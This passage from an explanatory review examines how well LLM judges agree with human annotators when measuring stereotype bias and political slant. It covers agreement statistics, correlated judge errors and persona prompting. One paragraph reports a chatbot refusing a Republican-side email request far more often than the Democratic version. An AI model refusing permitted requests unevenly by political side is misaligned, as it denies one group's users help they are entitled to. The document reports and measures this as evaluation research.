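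The favourable reading seems right for the researchers' main uses of the judge, which are finding promising questions and comparing averages over more than a hundred of them. Random errors largely cancel out in such averages, but a consistent error, such as overrating one kind of difference, would not. The study gives much less reason to trust the judge's score on a single pair of emails.

### Bias over a conversation

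People often talk to a chatbot for several turns, and bias may appear late in the conversation. In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) had one language model play the user. That model received a stereotype, such as "women are emotional", and asked the chatbot related questions without stating the stereotype, adapting each question to the chatbot's last answer. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every answer as biased or not. An answer counted as biased if it endorsed a stereotype or, less directly, justified or normalised one.

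Three authors independently labelled 125 answers from 25 conversations. All three agreed on 74% of the answers, so any two of them agreed on about 83%. The judge matched their majority label on 79%, slightly less often than the annotators matched each other, even though a majority label is usually easier to match than one person's.

Most of the answers were unbiased, so Hida and colleagues prefer a measure called Gwet's AC1 to kappa. It has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is

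2q(1 - q)

where q is the average share of items that the two raters call biased. If each of them flags 10%, AC1 puts chance agreement at 18%, while kappa puts it at 82%.

The choice has a large effect on the results:

| | Annotators with each other | Judge with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Kappa | 0.35 | 0.31 |

AC1 avoids the very low values that kappa can produce when bias is rare, but it has a serious weakness. In the earlier example of 100 responses, where a person and a judge each flag 10 and agree on five of them, kappa is 0.44 and AC1 is 0.88. For a useless judge that never flags anything, kappa falls to 0, but AC1 rises slightly to 0.89.

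GPT-4o-mini's AC1 of 0.70 may overstate how well it detects bias, because most answers were not flagged. The published figures are consistent with the judge and the annotator majority both flagging about 10 of the 125 answers, only one of them flagging 26, and neither flagging 89. On those numbers, a judge that never flagged anything would have had an AC1 of about 0.78. GPT-4o-mini's kappa of 0.31 is a better measure of its ability to detect bias, and it is fairly low. The annotators' kappa with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.35, so either the task was hard or the definition left room for different views.

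These errors matter for the study's main finding. Between the sixth and the tenth turn, another 8% to 11% of conversations, depending on the chatbot, had their first answer flagged as biased. A conversation counts as biased after a single flag, so every extra turn adds another chance of a false one. If a judge wrongly flagged one answer in 50, independently each time, 9.6% of unbiased conversations would have a flag by turn five and 18.3% by turn ten, an increase of about 9 points. Some of the late bias is probably real, but the judge isn't accurate enough to show how much.

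### Showing people the judge's reasons

In a second phase, the annotators reviewed the answers where they had disagreed with the judge. This time they saw the judge's label and explanation, and decided whether the label was acceptable. Agreement between the judge and the majority rose from 79% to 97%, and kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.91.

This does not show near-perfect agreement, as Hida and colleagues themselves caution. The annotators reconsidered only the answers on which they had disagreed with the judge, so agreement could rise but not fall. An annotator who agreed with the judge on 79% of answers and decided the other 21% again by tossing a coin would end up agreeing on about 90%.

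The question had also changed, since a person can believe that an answer is biased and still accept "not biased" as a defensible label. The annotators had just read an argument for one side, and a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any label, so the writing may have persuaded some of them. Agreement among the three annotators rose too, as one would expect if the same explanations had swayed them all in the same direction.

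The second phase suggests that many disagreements were over borderline cases, where the annotators did not hold their first view firmly. To tell whether annotators were correcting an error or had simply been persuaded by the explanation, researchers could show them explanations for both labels and include answers on which they had originally agreed with the judge.

### Agreement on a ranking

Kumar, Sahay and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Biases*, compared six chatbots rather than individual answers. They used a language model to write provocative statements about men or women, such as that men are much better at managing money, then swapped the gender in each to make a pair. GPT-4o scored the bias in each answer from 0 to 5, and each chatbot's score was the average difference between the two answers in a pair. Three crowd workers also read each pair of answers and decided by majority vote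 whether the two conveyed the same ideas.

The two methods ranked the chatbots in the same order, apart from a tie in the judge's scores. Llama 2 7B had the largest differences and GPT-4 the smallest. Two unrelated measures would be unlikely to produce such similar rankings. But the workers' figures for the three chatbots in the middle of the human ranking, 9.6%, 9.3% and 9.1%, are practically the same. With about 100 pairs per chatbot, the gap between the highest and lowest of these figures is roughly half a pair. The methods therefore agree mainly on which two chatbots came out worst and which came out best.

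The individual ratings were close to noise, with kappa between workers ranging from 0.01 to 0.20 on the questions about single answers, including how biased each one was. A ranking can still be reliable despite such noise, but it doesn't show that the judge agreed with people about any particular pair. Conveying different ideas is also not the same as being biased. Kumar and colleagues also picked pairs on which the judge disagreed with an automatic measure of positive or negative tone, so the sample was not typical of the chatbots' answers.

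### Labels that do not mention bias

People agree more when describing a text than when deciding whether it is biased. In *From Individuals to Interactions*, Xu and Wang (2025) asked models to write stories about a man and a woman in a given relationship, such as career consultant and client. The judge then answered three questions about each story: which character had the higher status, whether each had both strengths and weaknesses, and who was the main character. None of the labels mentioned bias, which the researchers calculated afterwards by comparing the results for men with those for women.

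Two women and two men labelled 100 stories. They agreed with each other far more than raters do in most studies of bias, with a multi-rater kappa between 0.68 and 0.71. The two model judges for which the paper gives results, GLM-4-9B and Mistral Small, had kappas of 0.51 to 0.78 with the human majority label. They did best on status and character, and worst on who the main character was.

This approach moves much of the dispute from the labels to which differences between men and women count as bias. That is an improvement, because the researchers' choice is at least visible. But a judge can agree well with people on the labels and still get the bias wrong. On status, GLM matched the human label in 82% of stories and Mistral in 86%. In stories by Gemini, women had the higher status more often than men by 4 percentage points according to GLM's labels, and by 22 points according to Mistral's.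 In stories by the smallest Qwen model, GLM's labels showed a small lean towards men and Mistral's a small lean towards women.

Two judges with the same accuracy can produce different measurements of bias. Suppose that in 100 stories the man has the higher status in 50 and the woman in the other 50, and that each judge mislabels 15 stories. If the first judge's errors are split almost evenly between men and women, it finds almost no bias. If the second gives the woman the higher status in all 15, it counts 65 stories for women and 35 for men, a gap of 30 points. Both judges are 85% accurate. Researchers who use a judge to measure bias should therefore also calculate the bias from human labels and check whether the two results match.

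*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) also measured unequal treatment indirectly, through the quality of answers. The researchers wrote 234 ordinary questions, such as how parents can support their children's education at home, and nine versions of each that mention a type of disability. A Qwen model rated chatbots' answers for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. Depending on the chatbot, the answer to the version mentioning a disability scored at least 5% lower in 23% to 57% of pairs. They compared the Qwen model's ratings with people's using Spearman's correlation.

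Quality is easier to define than bias, but a check of the judge would still have to show that it is equally reliable on both versions of a question, and a good correlation alone would not show that. The judge might know less about screen readers or sign language than about education in general, and so rate those answers less accurately. The percentages also count only the pairs in which the disability version scored worse. If scores varied at random, a sizeable share would fall by 5% or more without any unequal treatment, which is why Eloundou and colleagues subtract the reverse cases. Panda and colleagues did test average scores for one chatbot, on questions about visual impairment, and found a statistically significant drop.

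### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table brings the six studies together.

| Study | What the judge rates | Annotators | Human label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Harmful stereotype in a pair of answers | 40 crowd workers per pair | Mean | Pearson's r of 0.86 for gender, 0.34 to 0.75 for race |
| Staab and colleagues | Strength of bias across several answers | One to three crowd workers per question | Individual scores and their mean, median and maximum | Similar spread of differences, no coefficient |
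| Hida and colleagues | Whether one answer is biased | Three authors | Majority vote | AC1 of 0.70, kappa of 0.31 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Strength of bias in each answer | Three crowd workers per pair | Majority vote on whether two answers differ | Nearly the same ranking of six chatbots |
| Xu and Wang | Status, character and main role in a story | Two women and two men | Majority vote | Kappa of 0.51 to 0.78 |
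| Panda and colleagues | Quality of an answer | – | Quality ratings | Spearman's correlation |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they don't show that judges are excellent on gender stereotypes, good on stories and poor on conversations. The single set of labels from Hida and colleagues gives 79%, 0.70 or 0.31, depending on the measure. Pearson's r ignores differences in scale, whereas kappa counts every label that differs, and a mean of 40 ratings is easier to match than a majority of three.

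The figures also depend on how each study chose its material. Eloundou and colleagues picked pairs from across the judge's whole range, including the most blatant cases among more than 100,000. Xu and Wang drew their stories at random, and Kumar and colleagues looked for pairs on which two automatic measures conflicted. The same judge could get a high figure on the first kind of sample and a low one on the last.

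The studies also differ in whose judgments they use. Three authors who wrote the definition of bias together will tend to agree with each other more than strangers from 48 countries do, and perhaps also agree more with a judge that follows their definition. The questions differ too, from whether a stereotype is harmful to who has the higher status in a story. None of the results carries over to political slant, where the judge places a text on a left-to-right scale.

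Comparisons within one study are safer because the method stays the same. GPT-4o followed average opinion better on gender than on the Hispanic-white pairs, and the likely ranges for the two do not overlap. To compare judges across kinds of bias, researchers would need to use the same mix of clear and borderline items and equally large panels for each kind, and publish every individual rating so that others could calculate a matched human baseline.

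## How judges and people rate political slant

Researchers can study stereotypes by comparing how a chatbot treats two groups. Political slant is harder to measure because people disagree about where the middle is. Developers can test whether a chatbot handles requests from the left and the right equally well, or measure how far its answers lean. Both methods rely heavily on LLM judges, and the published checks mostly compare those judges with other models.

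### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a chatbot two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the responses on three criteria:

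- Even-handedness: both requests get helpful answers with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low.
- Opposing perspectives: the response acknowledges the other side, for example through caveats or by presenting its arguments.
- Refusals: the chatbot declines to help or to discuss a viewpoint.

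On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The judge scored two competitors slightly higher than Anthropic's models, so it showed no obvious favouritism toward Anthropic.

The first criterion measures symmetry between answers, not balance within each one, so two equally one-sided essays count as even-handed. That scoring is reasonable when the user has asked for a one-sided essay. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its responses.

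To check its judge, Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the responses. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with each other 85% of the time, and Anthropic concluded that models are substantially more consistent than people.

That may well be true, but the comparison omits how often the models agreed with the people, which is the most important number. Two models that agree with each other on 94% of pairs could agree with a typical person on 90% or on only 70%, and the published figures are consistent with either.

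Correcting for chance would also lower the agreement figures. Suppose every grader calls nine pairs in ten even-handed, which is close to the six chatbots' average score. Two graders would then agree on 82% of pairs by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, would be 0.67 for 94% agreement, 0.56 for 92%, and 0.17 for the human graders' 85%. The gap between models and people would be wider on this measure, but even the models' agreement would be far from perfect.

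Some of the models' disagreements were about what even-handedness means. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest gap between the GPT-5 and Claude graders was over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one response only noted that the issue was complex and people disagree, without doing what the user had asked, or in which both responses were helpful but one was more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs down. People could disagree in the same way, since an evasive answer can be seen as neutral or as unhelpful to one side.

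### Why several judges can share a mistake

Agreement between judges is good evidence of accuracy only if they tend to make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The task was natural language inference, and the reference was the majority label from 100 annotators. The effective number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k - 1)φ)

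where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and nine judges count as nine. If all the judges make exactly the same errors, φ is 1 and they count as one. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 2.6. The same measure gave 5.79 for human annotators.

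All nine model judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. They all gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the roughly 94% that Kohli estimated for independent judges with the same error rates. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

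"Wrong" here means different from the majority's answer, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be answers that a large minority of annotators also gave. This is still a concern for ratings of political slant, because if several models place the political centre slightly left or right of where most people place it, they will agree with each other and disagree with most people.

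None of these tasks was about politics, so the figure of 2.2 may not apply to judges of slant. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may also share political assumptions. At Kohli's correlation, three judges, as Fu and colleagues used, would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

### More recent scores

Anthropic still uses its own models as graders. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, reports results on the same 1,350 pairs, scored by "a Claude grader" of unspecified version. Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about one percentage point of each other on even-handedness. All three ran with Anthropic's public system prompt, which tells Claude to engage even-handedly with different viewpoints, so the scores may not apply to products other companies build with the same models.

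In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Anthropic published newer scores the next month in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from an AI-run website, reports the newer scores as 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The site checked five Anthropic pages and found no mention of the grader, the number of prompt pairs or the margin of error for these scores.

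The rise from 94% or 95% to 99% could reflect changes to the test as well as better chatbots. Before the June results, Anthropic changed how it grades responses in unusual formats, and the scores of older models shifted slightly. The choice of grader could matter more. In 2025, two graders disagreed on 6% to 8% of pairs, which is more than the rise of 4 or 5 points.

The Stochastic Parrot also ran its own test, with 36 pairs and judges from Alibaba and Google. The Alibaba judge rated Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34, while the Google judge rated each model even-handed on 35. These results support a high score, but 36 pairs are far too few to confirm 99%.

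The site's results for another chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, needed much less judgement. It refused the Republican version of one email request in seven of ten attempts, and the Democratic version in one of ten. Almost anyone can recognise a refusal, so people and judges should agree on such cases more easily than on which of two essays argues better. The repeated attempts also make it less likely that the difference was luck.

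### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that rates each answer on its own. The test uses about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In the neutral version on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative version, the user says the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military.

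The judge, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias and then gives a final score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased:

1. User invalidation: the answer dismisses the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
2. User escalation: it repeats and amplifies the user's political stance.
3. Personal political expression: the chatbot presents a political opinion as its own.
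4. Asymmetric coverage: it emphasises one perspective, or omits others, where several are legitimate and the user did not ask for only one.
5. Political refusals: it declines a political question without a valid reason.

A judge can often recognise the third kind from the wording alone. Recognising the fourth requires deciding which viewpoints are legitimate and how much space each deserves, and people with different politics will often disagree about that.

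OpenAI also created reference responses to illustrate the standard of objectivity in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It used these responses to develop the judge's instructions and check its scores. A high bias score for a reference response, or a low one for a clearly slanted answer, would have shown a problem with the judge, the instructions or the reference.

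The reference responses can therefore test whether the judge applies OpenAI's standard, but not whether liberals and conservatives would accept that standard or find the responses objective. Because OpenAI used these responses to refine the instructions, good scores on them are weaker evidence than good scores on new ones. OpenAI reports no comparison between the judge and human raters.

Even the reference responses do not score zero, either because they contain a little bias or because the judge scores bias where OpenAI sees none. The chatbots' scores are also low. The two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. That drop is meaningful if the judge is consistent, but a score of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing what an unbiased answer would get.

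OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts reduced the objectivity of chatbots' answers more than charged conservative ones did. The chatbots may be more susceptible to pressure from the left, but the liberal prompts may also have been more extreme, or the judge may have detected bias more readily in one direction. Researchers could test the last explanation by having liberals and conservatives rate a sample of the same answers.

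OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses must be higher. Anthropic found that about 5.75% of US conversations on its Claude app touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones. That would still be low, but the estimate again depends on the judge being right.

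### Even-handed treatment and perceived slant

In a survey that asked directly about political slant, 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. Each person made 18 assessments, for a total of 180,126. They perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics.

Republicans, independents and many Democrats saw the models as left-leaning. This suggests that people don't simply see bias in whatever is far from their own views, since Democrats would then have seen the models as right-leaning. When the researchers told the models to take a neutral stance, the models gave more ambivalent answers, which people found more neutral. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

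These results are compatible with scores above 90% for even-handedness because the two methods measure different things. Suppose a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise, and a chatbot gives three arguments in favour and one against. Two other users ask for essays, one supporting a rise and one opposing it, and the chatbot writes two equally strong essays. A paired test that used only the essays would correctly score the chatbot as perfectly even-handed, and most readers of the first answer would also be right to say that it leans left.

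Readers can also rate a chatbot well when it does badly on a paired test. It might carefully describe both sides in answer to every neutral question, yet write much better essays for Democrats than for Republicans. Someone who asks only neutral questions would never notice. Which failure matters more depends partly on how people use chatbots. In Anthropic's sample of conversations, people asked questions that could help them reach their own conclusions, such as where a candidate stands, more often than they asked whom to vote for.

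A paired test also doesn't require the judge to say where the political centre is, because the judge compares the two responses with each other. But a rating of slant always depends on a centre, and readers supply their own. An answer in favour of public health insurance might seem left-wing in the United States and unremarkable in Britain.

An accurate answer can also seem slanted if the facts favour one side. The survey's researchers think this had little effect on their results, because they chose topics that depend on values rather than facts. They still describe perceived slant as only one of several things to consider. Perceived slant also differs from equal approval by each side, another possible standard of neutrality.

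### Comparing a judge's scale with people's

People and models can agree closely on which of two texts is further left. For the study by Fu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrote policy questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning response. Crowd workers picked the more left-leaning response, and their majority choice matched the model's label on 93.5% of 450 questions. This figure is probably a little too high for people in general, because workers had to score above 90% on a ten-question test to take part, and a single disagreement with the answer key excluded them.

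Agreeing on how far a text leans politically is harder. Fu and colleagues compared their three judges with three volunteers from their laboratory who had not worked on the study. The volunteers rated 100 chatbot responses from -3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). The responses came from conversations in which the user disclosed both an identity and an opinion, because the judges agreed with each other least on these. The judges' mean scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.626 with the volunteers' mean scores. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.73.

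Both sides of this comparison are averages of three ratings, so the figure describes the panel of judges rather than any one of them. The study doesn't report how closely the volunteers agreed with each other, so it is unclear whether another volunteer would have scored above or below 0.626. The table uses the earlier simple model of averaging to show what different levels of agreement would imply.

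| If two volunteers correlate at | An extra volunteer against the mean of three | A perfect judge against the mean of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

If the volunteers' ratings correlated with one another at about 0.5, the panel matched them as well as another volunteer would have, but it did worse than that if their ratings correlated more strongly. Three people from one laboratory are also a poor sample of American political opinion, so a judge could match them well and still place the centre where many Americans would not.

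Because a correlation ignores differences in scale, it also can't show whether the judges exaggerate. In one published example, a chatbot told a religious conservative who opposed stricter air-quality rules that such rules, though well-intentioned, can unfairly burden small businesses and families. It suggested a more balanced approach that considers both the environment and the local economy. The judges gave this reply an average of +8.5 on a scale that ends at +10, which corresponds to about +2.6 on the volunteers' scale, though many readers would probably call it mildly conservative.

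Exaggerated scores would affect the main results, which are shifts in score after a user reveals something political. Fu and colleagues assume that a judge's bias stays about the same across conditions. If a judge places every answer two points too far right, the error cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. But if the judges double every distance from the centre, they also double every shift. The human comparison used the scores themselves and did not test the shifts.

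The volunteers also rated only the lean, so there is no human check on the judges' four yes/no flags for one-sided writing. Even when the chatbots knew nothing about the user, the judges flagged loaded or lopsided framing in a surprising 71% to 93% of responses about energy policy, depending on the chatbot. Flags for moral judgements that went beyond the evidence were about as common, but less surprising because the instructions had asked for an opinion. The chatbots may have framed most of their answers unfairly, or the judges may have flagged wording that most people would accept. Two of the three judges were also among the 13 chatbots tested, so they rated some of their own answers.

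## Whether a judge can stand in for individual annotators

A judge usually gives a single rating instead of the spread that a panel of annotators gives. If developers replace the panel with the judge, its rating may be closer to some people's views than to others'. Researchers have therefore studied whose views a judge reflects, whether it can answer as a particular kind of person, and whether it can predict how a panel's ratings would divide. Almost all their data are ratings of toxicity, hate speech, emotions or political texts rather than of bias in chatbot answers.

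### Whose view a judge matches by default

Brown and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets, two on toxicity, one on offensiveness and one on politeness. They compared each label with the individual annotators' labels and tested whether an annotator's gender, race or education predicted agreement with the model.

These traits made little difference. The results ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.50 means that a judge is equally likely to agree with either of two groups. The direction also varied, with the models agreeing more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness but more with non-white annotators in the one toxicity dataset that recorded race.

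Within each dataset, the three models mostly leaned toward the same group of annotators. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that the lean comes from the texts or the annotator pool rather than from the models. The lean changed direction between datasets, which is evidence against a general preference for white annotators. But the same pattern would appear if the models shared a lean that shows up only on certain subjects, and they may.

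Disagreement among the annotators, measured as label entropy, predicted a judge's agreement with individual annotators far better than any demographic trait did. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly arithmetic. If ten annotators all call a text toxic, a judge can match all ten, but if they split 6 to 4, it can match six at most. Entropy is the same for everyone who rated a text, so it can predict which texts a judge and an annotator will disagree about, but not which annotators the judge will agree with.

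The small demographic differences are therefore better evidence that these judges are fairly neutral. But they cover only broad groups, because the study combined all non-white annotators into one group. If a judge agreed more with Asian annotators and less with Black ones, the two differences could cancel out.

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) had volunteers from 87 countries rate 300 descriptions of behaviour, such as "telling a woman what to do", for social acceptability, and another 300 texts for hate speech. They averaged each demographic group's ratings of each text separately and correlated the averages with GPT-4's answers. They conclude that models and datasets align mostly with Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

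However, the groups differed greatly in size, and an average of many ratings is easier to match than an average of few. The last column of the table shows how well GPT-4's answers on social acceptability would correlate with those of a single member of each group, as estimated by applying the earlier averaging formula in reverse.

| Volunteers | Ratings per text | GPT-4 with the group's mean | GPT-4 with one member (estimate) |
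|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.3 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Asian | 3.9 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Black | 1.6 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Latino | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Most of the gap disappears. The estimates for the two smallest groups may be slightly too high, because each group probably left some texts unrated, so the other texts had more ratings from that group than the table shows. Allowing for this would lower both estimates to about 0.50. For hate speech, the uncorrected correlations were already similar for white (0.38), Asian (0.39) and Black (0.37) volunteers, but lower for Latino volunteers (0.31).

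A larger gap between countries may have a similar cause. On social acceptability, GPT-4 correlated at 0.74 with people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries and at 0.47 with those from a group of African and Islamic countries. The second group supplied only about one rating per text, and its members agreed little with each other (alpha of 0.20). Under the simple model of averaging, even a perfect judge would correlate with their ratings at only about 0.45 to 0.54.

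*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found a more consistent skew in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Every instruction-tuned judge matched the label distributions of white annotators more closely than those of Black or Asian annotators, and those of college-educated annotators more closely than those of less educated ones. Differences by gender were below 0.01. Comparing the judges with a single aggregated label would have hidden the skew. Group size can also affect these comparisons, since a distribution based on fewer people is noisier and harder to match.

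Omar and colleagues tested language-model judges on the 350 chatbot conversations from Aroyo and colleagues, on which six models from 2024 had scored worse than chance. Newer models did much better. Gemma-3-12B, Gemini-3.1-Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 passed the *AltRA-Test* against the whole annotator pool, each with its best prompt. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma passed in all of them, and the other three failed in the Latinx group.

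This is the clearest case of a pooled result masking a problem with one group, but the cause is uncertain. Latine raters had the highest chance-corrected agreement in this dataset, and when a group's members agree closely, an added rater is more likely to lower their agreement. The three models may have failed with this group partly for that reason, and not only because their labels are further from its members' views.

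### Texts that divide people

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* argues that models disagree with people mostly on texts that people also disagree about. For the paper, three researchers took one yes/no question from each of 14 political-science studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. They and 13 models labelled 100 texts per question, using the same written instructions.

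The human coders' alpha averaged 0.61 on the seven questions where they agreed most, and all the models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven questions, the coders' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

To see where models and people differ, the researchers set aside one coder at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. On the seven better questions, models matched the coder who had been set aside on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they did not. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement between models and people reflects ambiguity in the texts or instructions rather than errors by the models. But texts that are hard to label correctly, or on which people's standards differ, would produce the same pattern.

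With yes/no labels, when two coders disagree, the third has to side with one of them and so is always part of a 2-to-1 majority. The 66% therefore means that the models sided with the majority on about two thirds of the divided texts and with the lone dissenter on the rest.

These averages can't show whether the same coder was outvoted every time or each of the three dissented some of the time. That difference is important if a judge is meant to stand in for individual annotators.

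The researchers tested how much the instructions affected agreement on one question, whether speakers discuss an adversary's domestic politics. After they rewrote the definitions and rules, their agreement with each other rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two of the smallest models did worse with the longer instructions. The original instructions had probably caused much of the disagreement, although the coders were relabelling the same texts, which may also have raised their agreement.

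The models disagreed more on texts that divided the coders, but still less than the coders did. Gini impurity, 2p(1 - p), measures this disagreement, where p is the share answering yes. Among the models, it averaged 0.25 on divided texts, about what an 11-to-2 split among the 13 models would give. A 2-to-1 split among three coders gives 0.44. A panel of models can therefore help find contested texts, but its votes will tend to understate how contested they are.

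The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the three coders less than the recent models did. Jha, by contrast, found model judges slightly closer to crowd workers than to experts. The three coders were PhD students with training in political science, so the comparison with them shows that models can apply written instructions about as consistently as such readers, but not how closely models would match people with different backgrounds.

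### Asking a judge to answer as someone else

Developers who want a particular group's view can try persona prompting. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, tested this on about 136,000 labels from more than 8,000 people. For each label, they gave a model the annotator's recorded traits, such as age, race, religion and political views, and had it label the same post. This way they could check whether differences between groups of people also appeared between the matching personas.

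They measured the prevalence and intensity of these differences. Suppose two groups label 100 posts and disagree on 20, and the first group sees more hate than the second in 15 of those. The prevalence is 20/100, or 0.20. The intensity is (15 - 5)/20, or 0.50, where 1 would mean that the first group saw more hate in every disagreement and -1 that it always saw less.

The researchers compared 1,950 combinations of an annotator trait and a target of hate. People with and without the trait differed significantly in 900 combinations, but personas with and without it did so in only 65. Across the 36 combinations where both people and personas showed a difference, prevalence correlated at 0.491, meaning that personas tended to disagree more often where people did. Intensity correlated at -0.105, meaning that the direction of disagreement among personas was almost unrelated to the direction among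 people. One exception was that men and male personas both saw more hate towards gay people than others did.

With 36 cases, a correlation of -0.105 has a 95% interval of about -0.42 to 0.23, which rules out a close match but not a weak one. Three other models gave similar results, but all four were small open models with at most about 11 billion parameters, so larger and newer models may do better. The count of 900 may also be too high, because the tests compared labels rather than people, and each person contributed about 17 labels. Maurer and colleagues found with other data that a few strict individuals can look like a group difference when labels are compared this way.

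Describing a person in more detail may change a model judge's answers without bringing them closer to that person's. Giorgi and colleagues found that personas with fewer traits changed the model's labels less, and *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding attributes can lower a model's agreement with people.

Hu and Collier explain that the gains are limited because annotators' recorded traits account for so little of the variation in ratings that even a judge that used them perfectly could gain little from them. They also gave personas to six models and compared the predictions with individual ratings. On three datasets with five-point scales, personas reduced the average error by 0.05 to 0.22 points, but kappa hardly changed. GPT-4, the best model overall, did slightly worse with personas on all three.

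Some of the apparent gains can't have come from information about the person. In the toxicity data from Sap and colleagues, giving Llama-2-70b a persona lowered its average error from 1.70 to 0.91 points, although the traits explained only about 3% of the variation. The longer prompt probably corrected a general problem with the model's ratings. To test this, researchers could give the judge a random other annotator's traits and see whether the improvement remains.

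Personas worked much better when traits predicted the answers. On questions from a survey of American voters, one of the best models captured 81% of the variation that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variation, the model often captured almost none of it. Most of the rating datasets fall into that range.

### Learning from a person's earlier ratings

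A judge can also learn about a person from how they rated other texts. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams predicted human ratings in four datasets, none of them about bias. One of the two tasks was to predict each annotator's label. The table compares the best system for each dataset with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. For the two rating scales, the error is the average distance between the predicted rating and the person's, as a share of the scale's length.

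| What people rated | Annotators in the dataset | Error of the best system | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Sarcasm, 1 to 6 | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |
| Whether two questions mean the same, -5 to 5 | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |

The overall winning team gave its model as many of a person's earlier ratings as possible. It found that these examples produced large gains, while demographic information had a negligible effect. The second-place team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025), also predicted individual labels from past examples, using ten per annotator. Demographic information, particularly nationality and ethnicity, helped some of the smaller models that other teams trained.

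The best results come from the two datasets in which the same four people rated nearly every item and explained their labels in writing. The top systems used those explanations. The irony data, which had hundreds of annotators and no explanations, are closer to what most studies of bias collect, and the best system barely improved on the baseline for them. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well these methods work for new annotators.

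### Measuring a predicted spread

Developers may not need to know which label each person would choose if a judge can predict how a group would divide. Total variation distance measures the error in such a prediction. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the share of people who chose each label and the share the judge predicted for it. The distance is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 when the two distributions have no label in common.

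Suppose 60% of annotators call the two co-founder emails biased and 40% don't, while a judge predicts 95% and 5%. The distance is

½ × (|0.60 - 0.95| + |0.40 - 0.05|) = 0.35

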